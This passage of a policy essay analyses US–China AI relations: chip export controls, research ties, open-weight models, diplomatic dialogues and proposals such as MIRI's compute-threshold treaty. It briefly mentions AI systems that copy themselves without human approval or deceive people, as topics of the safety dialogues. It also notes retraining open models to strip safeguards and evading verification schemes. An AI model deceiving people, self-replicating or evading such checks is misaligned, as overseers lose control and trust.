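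The US government learns more about who uses American chips when they are sold legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets companies apply to sell the H200, a chip much more powerful than the H20, to customers in China. Applicants must list remote users in China and seven other places, have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory, and limit shipments to China to half the number they have shipped to American customers. This is an example of the panopticon effect, since buyers must accept some surveillance to get the chips. The US government gets no list of users if buyers turn to smugglers or a Chinese manufacturer instead.

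Surveillance can also put buyers off. In 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring security mechanisms in exported chips, and China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the security of the H20. A Chinese company could reasonably worry about hardware that a rival government wants to be able to track, though the Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing might have been using the issue to obtain technical disclosures and better chips.

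### The dispute over selling AI chips

Nvidia argues that the United States gains if Chinese developers keep building on American technology. In an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had about 95 per cent of China's market before the export controls, and that America should protect its security but also compete and export as much as it can. If China stayed dependent on American technology, the United States would keep the income and the power to cut off supply.

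One weakness in this argument is that the buyer also has a choice, as the first months of H200 sales show. Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025, but by late February Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). A government that expects to lose access to a product has good reason not to become dependent on it again, however good the product is. Nvidia's argument also favours its own sales, which doesn't make it wrong but calls for the same caution as the British gunmakers' warnings about Krupp.

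Supporters of export controls say selling chips to a rival speeds up its military development. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to put commercial advances to military use, and some American technology has reached China's armed forces. In 2025 the American software company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021.

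There is strong evidence that more American chips would help Chinese AI. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was considering letting companies buy 200,000 Nvidia H200 chips, less than half of what they had asked for. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that the government wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training AI models. A government committed to self-sufficiency would hardly consider allowing the purchases if Chinese factories could meet the demand.

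How much the chips would help the Chinese military is less clear. The companies reportedly due to receive them included Alibaba and ByteDance, which mostly serve civilian customers. But the military could also use the same AI models, and outsiders would struggle to tell military use from civilian use, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

The orders are a rare example of organic transparency in this trade. By asking for more than 400,000 chips, Chinese companies revealed to an American supplier roughly how short of computing power they were. They had no duty to disclose this, and they had reason to be fairly honest because they wanted the chips. But they might have asked for more than they needed, expecting to get only part of it. The orders also didn't reveal how the companies would use the chips.

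A third group argues that the controls backfired by driving China to make its own chips. Domestic companies were forecast to hold 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. By June 2026 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, had overtaken Nvidia in that market.

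But if Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei's market share there will rise even if Huawei makes no more chips than before. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some outside estimates were several times higher. Huawei also relied on foreign supplies. It had used other firms to get its chips made in Taiwan, and some experts see advanced memory as a serious obstacle to making more of them in China.

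China also wanted to make its own chips before the United States tried to stop it, and in 2014 it adopted a plan to reach the world's leading level in every part of the chip industry by 2030. The later controls probably made that plan more urgent, and they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips even when these were less capable. Ending the controls completely would probably not reverse this.

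Both sides are partly right, because the controls have kept China short of chips for now but have also given it more reason to make its own later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how soon Chinese factories catch up and how valuable a few years' lead in AI is, neither of which can be determined from the sales figures.

The experiment with licensed sales may already be over. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter. On 17 November, it said it was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). After Huang's return to China, Chinese state-backed media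 again called for technological self-reliance (*Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*, 2026).

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to work together on the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. The first to sign its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain, and India joined in February 2026. China is not a member. Each member has something the others need, and together they hope to rely less on suppliers that might cut them off.

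Ties like these may well increase trust among the members, but having other suppliers could also make a conflict with China less economically damaging for them, as in Martin and colleagues' model. If Pax Silica finds other sources of magnets, Beijing will lose much of the leverage that led Washington to negotiate in 2025. Pax Silica is also very different from the European Coal and Steel Community, which included West Germany, the country France feared.

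Membership does not guarantee trust either. Singapore belongs to the group, but the United States put it on the November list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

### Has mutual dependence restrained either government?

There is good evidence that it has restrained their use of economic weapons. The United States reportedly held back export controls during the tariff talks of 2025, gave up its software restrictions to get magnets, and suspended its rule on subsidiaries. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. China suspended its broadest rare-earth controls within weeks of announcing them.

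However, this restraint came only after each side had hurt the other or threatened to, so it looks more like deterrence than trust. It has also been temporary, and in late 2026 the truce was due to last only a few more weeks. Domestic politics may also explain some of the restraint, since farm exports matter in several American states and Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections.

There is no sign that trade dependence has slowed military build-ups. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent each year from 2023 to 2025, and American military spending remained far higher than China's. Both governments also kept advancing their AI industries. Budgets might have grown faster without the trade, but nothing in the negotiations suggests that either side offered to protect it by building fewer weapons.

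The expectation that trade will be cut off has clearly intensified the economic side of the rivalry, as Copeland's trade expectations theory predicts. Chinese companies appear to have stockpiled chips and chipmaking tools after restrictions were announced but before they were enforced. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine. These precautions make sense, but they also make the side that takes them more willing to risk another cut-off, because it would suffer less from one.

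They also remove a reassuring signal, because both governments are becoming less vulnerable to an embargo. Neither can easily tell whether the other is protecting itself from the next trade dispute or preparing for something worse.

Taiwan makes this uncertainty more dangerous. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and China claims the island as its territory. When Chinese companies could buy those chips freely, a war over Taiwan would have cut off their supply. The controls have already blocked much of that supply, so protecting it is no longer a strong reason for China to avoid a war, though China still has many others, including the risk of fighting the United States.

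## Research ties between American and Chinese AI

American and Chinese AI researchers have close ties despite the fight over chips. Many studied at the same universities, and they submit papers to the same conferences and build on each other's methods. They also swap papers and celebrate new models on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, according to *US and China AI researchers maintain deep ties despite competition*, PulseAugur's summary of Viola Zhou's May 2026 report for Rest of World. This contact is more promising for organic transparency than trade in magnets or soybeans, because the researchers discuss the technology the two governments are competing over.

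### Joint papers

In the ten years to early 2025, American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University figures in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But the joint work is shrinking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced co-authorship in 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, and since 2022 the network has been splitting into an American and a Chinese cluster. US–Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's report on the same research, *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

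Across all sciences, US–Chinese joint papers fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022, according to the Quincy Institute. American scientists' joint papers with the European Union grew by 21 per cent between 2017 and 2024, and those with India nearly doubled, so they were not withdrawing from foreign partners in general. The topics of US–Chinese papers also changed over a decade, with those on advanced neural network applications falling by 54 per cent and those on seismic imaging rising by 42 per cent. The neural network label is loose, and some of the missing authors may have moved on to newer topics, but the pattern still looks like a retreat from subjects that governments consider sensitive.

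Co-authors learn things the finished paper leaves out, such as which experiments failed and what the other group plans to try next. The Quincy Institute worries that Americans are losing this early view of Chinese research while Chinese scientists can still read what Americans publish. In AI the imbalance is partly reversed, because the leading American companies now publish less than their Chinese rivals.

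### Where the researchers work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, follows more than 10,000 researchers who had papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It counts researchers as Chinese in origin if they took their first degree in China.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
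| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

More Chinese researchers now stay at home, but American laboratories still depend heavily on those who leave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university, and that a leaked list suggested half of Meta's first superintelligence team came from China. Most of those who came earlier have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked up 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions and 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities.

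A Chinese-born engineer in California can easily read Chinese papers and may have old classmates at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Hardly any Americans hold comparable positions in Chinese laboratories. China still struggles to recruit foreigners, despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering generous grants (*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, The Straits Times, 2026). Americans therefore learn about Chinese AI largely from people who left China, and whose knowledge goes out of date.

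The supply of such people may also run out. A study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford found that China now produces researchers who work on its most advanced models and have never trained, worked or published abroad (Hsiao 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*). A Singapore-based scholar quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less. He expects "the tacit layer", the practical knowledge that people carry with them and rarely write down, to stop moving.

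Student numbers are even more lopsided. About 266,000 Chinese students in all subjects were enrolled in the United States in 2024–25, down from a peak of 372,000 five years earlier, according to the Institute of International Education's Open Doors survey. Nicholas Burns, then the American ambassador in Beijing, said fewer than 900 Americans were studying in China in 2024. The Soviet and American governments, by contrast, insisted on equal quotas, though these were tiny.

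Conferences are harder to replace than a single partnership because they bring together people who would never arrange to meet. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a leading sponsor of the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego and ran a recruiting booth there, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published rules for the next meeting that appeared to ban every institution under American sanctions, including Huawei. They withdrew the rules four days later and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott, and the China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count papers at the 2026 conference when it assesses scientists' work. One former organiser told The Wire China that many of his Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit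 papers.

The 2026 NeurIPS meeting opens on 6 December in Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). A misunderstanding between a private foundation and its lawyers put years of contact at risk within a week, although neither government had decided to end that contact.

### Fear of prosecution

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or positions rather than stolen secrets. In MIT Technology Review, Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) counted 148 defendants, of whom nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

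Joint papers across all sciences peaked in 2017, a year before the initiative began, so it can't have started that decline. Joint AI papers peaked in 2019, which fits the initiative's timing better. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who helped run the 2025 NeurIPS conference, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a large public university in the US said he now rarely sees applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. His work is open for anyone to read, but he limits contact with Chinese colleagues because it might attract attention.

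Chinese researchers have grown more cautious too. The Quincy Institute describes researchers who avoid American partnerships because they see them as a risk to their careers, not because Beijing has ordered them to.

The science and technology agreement between the two governments has also narrowed. They first signed it in 1979 and renewed it for five years in December 2024. The new version covers basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies such as AI. It requires reciprocity, adds rules on data security and sets up a way to settle disputes. Universities can still work together on AI, but they can't cite the agreement if someone questions a project.

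### What a published model gives away

Much of what Americans know about Chinese AI no longer depends on personal contact. Chinese companies have released many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outside researchers can run any test on these models, study their design, retrain them to find out what they can do without safeguards, and look for hidden instructions.

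Published details also let outsiders check a company's claims against one another. For example, many people doubted that DeepSeek had trained its V3 model of December 2024 as cheaply as it said, but they could test the figures in its report for consistency. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens, so training would have taken 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which implies about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, a speed the H800 can plausibly sustain.

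The figures are consistent with each other, which makes the claim more credible. But readers can check only the number of parameters against the published model. The amount of training data and the chip hours are DeepSeek's own reports, and its total left out the cost of earlier experiments.

This information reaches officials. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded several DeepSeek models, ran them on its own servers and concluded that they lagged behind American models and were easier to hijack. In the autumn of 2026 Washington told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Specialists can still study the models elsewhere, but fewer officials will have first-hand experience of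 them.

Published information can also go unread. In January 2025, investors panicked over DeepSeek and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, even though DeepSeek's V3 report had been public for a month. German admirals had similarly overlooked public British budgets.

Chinese researchers can learn less about American models than American researchers can about Chinese ones. The best American models run only on their makers' computers, so users can ask them questions but can't examine their inner workings. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, although access to Anthropic's Claude is sold there on the black market. Some American companies, including Nvidia, release open-weight models, but these are not the most capable American systems.

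### The case for mutual legibility

Nathan Labenz, an AI podcast host, spent two weeks in China in 2026 and came back worried that this visibility might be lost. He set out his argument in September in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. He wants the two countries to keep what he calls mutual legibility, meaning that each can understand what the other's AI systems are and can do.

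He begins by observing that both countries now build the same kind of AI with much the same methods and hardware. Since Chinese companies publish in English and share their models, Americans can see roughly what China has. Export controls, however, are pushing China to develop its own chips. Researchers tend to favour methods that run well on the chips they have, and engineers then improve the chips to suit those methods. Small differences between the two countries' AI could therefore grow, and grow faster if AI begins to speed up research. If Chinese companies also stopped publishing, as American ones largely have, each country could face a kind of AI that it didn't understand.

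Labenz thinks this is when governments would make their worst mistakes. One might wrongly believe it had a lead and should use it before the lead disappeared, while the other might fear it had fallen behind for good. In Fearon's model of war as a failed bargain, the two sides would disagree more about who would win, leaving less room for a deal.

When Labenz asked people in China whether this worried them, they said "not yet", and that the time to worry would be when Chinese chips were good enough for the country to go entirely its own way. He would therefore sell chips to China in return for Chinese manufacturing knowledge, partly to keep the two countries' technologies on the same path. This view conflicts with that of Anthropic, which sponsors his podcast and supports strict chip controls.

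The hardware has begun to diverge. DeepSeek optimised its V4 models for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to PulseAugur's *US and China diverge in AI race as tech ecosystems grow apart*. But different chips need not make AI opaque to outsiders. Google has trained its models on its own chips for years, and people don't generally regard them as a different kind of technology from models trained on Nvidia's. Google's engineers publish papers and move to other companies, which helps keep methods similar. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, likewise argues that governments can restrict access to hardware but that software still spreads across borders.

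The chips are therefore probably the less important half of Labenz's argument. Americans could still convert and study Chinese models built entirely on Huawei hardware if China kept publishing them, but they would know little about unpublished models, even those built on Nvidia chips. Chip sales keep Chinese AI legible to Americans only if they also encourage Chinese companies to stay open, and that link is much less certain.

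He has a stronger case that the United States would lose more from secrecy. Many Chinese citizens live in the United States and read English, while few Americans live in China or read Chinese. If both countries stopped publishing, China would probably keep its secrets more easily than the United States would.

Being able to see a rival's work can also encourage racing. President Trump called DeepSeek's success in January 2025 a wake-up call for American industry. Tao cites Stanford University figures showing that by March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the top Chinese one in a public ranking based on users' votes. A government that sees a rival this close behind may decide to speed up. Labenz answers that people would be far more frightened of a rival whose systems were a complete mystery. That seems likely, but it means openness may make the race less reckless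 rather than slower. Neither American nor Chinese companies have visibly slowed development because they could see each other's work.

### What ordinary contact leaves hidden

An open-weight model shows only what a company chose to publish, and the company may keep a stronger one for itself. An army can download a civilian model, train it further on secret data and use it without leaving a trace in the public version. Visiting researchers would not learn of a secret training run unless they knew the people in charge of the computers. Friendly scientific contact can coexist with a hidden project, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

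The people who know the most are the least free to talk. Staff at leading American AI companies told Labenz that they would like to visit China but considered it too dangerous. Others feared that a trip would prevent them from getting a security clearance in the future. Confidentiality agreements limit what an engineer can tell an old classmate, even when both are in the same city.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

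A Chinese official reading the statement would learn that American companies had unreleased models capable of such work, but not which Chinese systems were exposed or what American intelligence agencies might do with the knowledge. Ordinary contact had not revealed this capability before the companies chose to announce it, and their limited disclosure could easily make Beijing more suspicious. The companies still had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods would have helped attackers everywhere. This is an unusually clear case of the transparency-security trade-off, because the details a rival would need to judge the danger would also let it exploit the weakness.

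### Theft and copying

Contact also creates opportunities for theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he had taken more than two thousand pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese companies. Google had kept the documents secret, so openness did not cause this crime. But a government that fears more such cases will be tempted to restrict everyone who resembles him, as the China Initiative showed.

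The dispute over distillation is less clear-cut. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but American companies forbid rivals to do it with theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Labenz finds such complaints hard to accept from companies that trained their own models on the whole internet.

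Whether or not the accusation is true, it gives American companies a reason to check users' identities, block accounts and hide their models' reasoning, so Chinese researchers see less of American AI. But a model trained on another model's answers tends to resemble it. If Anthropic's charge is correct, copying has been helping to keep the two countries' systems alike, a similarity Labenz wants to preserve.

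### Misunderstanding and real disagreement

A state can know what a rival's AI models can do without knowing what the rival intends to do with them. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), a group from Cambridge and Beijing, address this problem in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argue that misunderstanding undermines trust between cultures more than people usually suppose, and that basic disagreement undermines it less. For instance, Western reports often described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a patchwork of local schemes and blacklists.

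The paper also argues that countries can cooperate even where their values really do differ. They don't need to agree about every use of AI, and they may accept the same practical rule for different reasons. A Chinese official and an American engineer could both want AI kept away from the launch of nuclear weapons, even if they disagree about free speech. The paper makes a reasoned case but doesn't measure how much distrust comes from mistaken beliefs. Better information would also confirm some fears, such as those about the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang.

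In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground by comparing more than 40 government and company documents in their original languages. They found moderate or strong overlap in several areas, including concern about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms. This overlap is useful for choosing what to discuss, but it is weaker evidence of shared intentions, because similar words can describe different policies. For example, China requires companies to file details of some algorithms with a state regulator, a form of transparency that many Americans would not want.

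Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then colleagues at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that Beijing's lax attitude to technological hazards and its record of mishandling crises make a serious AI accident more likely there. If they are right, meetings with safety-minded Chinese scientists could falsely reassure Americans, because those scientists would not make the decisions in an emergency.

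Labenz returned from China convinced that it has a real culture of AI safety, with research and regulation much like those in the West. However, he visited for only two weeks, and his sources spoke anonymously. Labenz and Drexel are partly describing different things, since researchers may care a great deal about safety in a system that still conceals its accidents. The case of He Jiankui, the scientist who created gene-edited babies in 2018, is consistent with both accounts. Nobody stopped him beforehand, but a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

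### Scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the closest successors to the Pugwash meetings, have brought leading Western and Chinese researchers together five times since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, took part.

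A separate dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University has met twelve times since 2019. Its main product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The dialogue has continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li. Li attributes this partly to funding from private foundations, which means neither government can end the talks by cutting a budget.

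That independence has a drawback, as Li acknowledges. The Americans who attend have little to do with the think tanks and officials who shape policy in Washington. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, so what they learn may be more likely to reach officials, but their American colleagues can't always tell whether they are giving their own opinion or an official one. Americans had the same difficulty with Velikhov in the 1980s, though his closeness to Gorbachev also made him useful. The American side of the AI dialogues has no obvious equivalent to him.

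Li wants Washington to treat the talks as a source of intelligence and have participants brief Congress. More officials would then learn what was said, but Chinese scientists might speak less freely if they knew their remarks would be recorded as intelligence.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Some safety research is risky to share with a rival. Better methods for controlling a model can also make it more useful to an army, and a test for whether AI can help build a biological weapon may show someone how to build one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider such risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each kind of research, they ask whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm.

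Verification methods do well on these tests, as do shared protocols, meaning agreed procedures for handling AI safely. For example, two teams could use computers that held no secrets to work on a way to prove that a data centre was not training a forbidden model. They would not have to show each other their best systems. But finding flaws in such a method also shows how to cheat it, so the partners would need to agree in advance on how to handle any flaws they found.

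Uncertainty about the law may be blocking even this low-risk work. Labenz says that American export controls have discouraged joint safety research, and he wants Washington to state plainly that such projects are allowed. It could do so easily and without selling any more chips. Joint work also helps with verification, because a government is more likely to believe a measurement if its own scientists helped design the instrument. The joint seismic stations of the 1980s had a similar advantage.

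## Agreements and proposals on AI between Washington and Beijing

Scientists' dialogues can't bind governments, so any lasting limit on AI would have to come from the governments themselves. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said their leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government had accepted a binding limit on the AI it could build.

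### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement.

That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it included no means of verification. Verifying it would be hard because the software that controls a country's nuclear forces is among its most closely guarded secrets. The two countries also gave up little by making the promise if neither had planned to automate that decision.

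When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they chartered joint boards on trade and investment. Ng lists better communication about AI risks among the results of that summit and the one in Washington in September. The specific steps came in September. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks shortly before the Washington summit. The word "first" leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, but the setting shows that trade officials had taken over the subject.

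After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that the administration calls all AI "super intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

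According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the summit, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The incident channel has the clearest practical use, but the governments left its rules open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides still had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, how quickly to report it, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that they had left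 the specifics for November because time was short in September.

Even with good rules, the channel would carry only what a government knew and chose to disclose. Private companies run the most advanced American models, so the US government would have to learn of an accident from them before disclosing it.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same month. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

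On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the 19 November meeting, mentions no session of the dialogue. Bessent didn't mention one either in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Five days after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

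There is therefore no good public evidence that officials held the planned working session. Yonhap thought the White House's "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting. If so, the governments kept to their timetable, but the leaders could hardly have settled the rules for reporting incidents in a one-hour meeting that also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan.

The main addition in Shenzhen was the understanding on military AI, which is vague. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A missile defence system that fires within seconds might break the first rule but not the second. Xinhua reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military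 AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had published the same commitment.

Other remarks that week were less favourable to restraint. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

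Linking AI to the trade talks has brought regular meetings on AI and the attention of senior officials. But a dispute over soybeans or magnets could also interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to help countries, especially developing ones, share the benefits of AI and to coordinate their rules and technical standards. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

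The organisation would mainly add ties rather than inspections. It might give officials from many countries regular contact with Chinese engineers, and it would give China more influence over the standards those countries adopt. Washington would learn little from either about China's most advanced systems. Without the United States, the organisation also can't make the two rivals more visible to each other, although third countries could learn something about both. Yuyuan Tantian likewise argued that more countries should have a voice in AI governance because dangerous models could affect all of them.

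### Four plans for a larger agreement

Researchers and former officials have made proposals that go much further than the two governments have. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib favour a joint US–Chinese AI laboratory. Plan A, in *AI 2040*, combines full transparency about research with a deal meant to work without trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that fears superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose relying on deterrence.

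| Proposal | What each side would see | How cheating could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | The work done inside it | Absent experts or chips, and outside intelligence |
| Plan A | The other side's AI research | Chips or researchers that the disclosed work doesn't account for |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Where AI chips are and how they are used | Chip records, inspections, interviews and intelligence |
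| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Mostly what spies and satellites find | The same intelligence, though there is no agreed limit to break |

Of these proposals, the joint laboratory depends most on ties between the two countries. Each government would learn about the work from its own staff, who would know about failed experiments and future plans as well as finished models. The plan also addresses Fearon's problem of a rising state that can't convince its rival it will keep a bargain once it is stronger. If both countries got the technology at the same time, neither would have reason to attack before the other grew too strong.

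But neither side would learn from the laboratory what the other was doing elsewhere. A government could send its second-best engineers to the laboratory and keep the best for a secret project. Detecting this would require some of the checks the laboratory was meant to replace. If the partnership broke up, both teams would go home with the same methods and start a closer race than before. In 2026 Washington was trying to stop Chinese companies from even renting advanced chips abroad, so it was very unlikely to build a shared laboratory with China.

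Plan A would make the research visible without requiring the two countries to work in the same laboratory. Outside experts could see whether a team was studying safety or trying to build something more dangerous, which satellites can't show. But open research doesn't reveal an undeclared data centre, so for the deal to work without trust, each side would also need a reasonably complete count of the other's chips.

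Plan A also faces a severe trade-off between transparency and security. If a country that is a year ahead discloses everything, its lead may shrink to a few weeks. It would then have less to gain from breaking the deal but more to fear if the other country broke it. Some results, such as a new way to break encryption, would be dangerous in anyone's hands. A deal could exempt those results from disclosure, but a country could use the exemption to hide violations.

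MIRI's draft agreement relies much more on checking. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover a repeat of DeepSeek's 2024 training run for V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

The following estimates assume that each H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second in training, which is a realistic speed.

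| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

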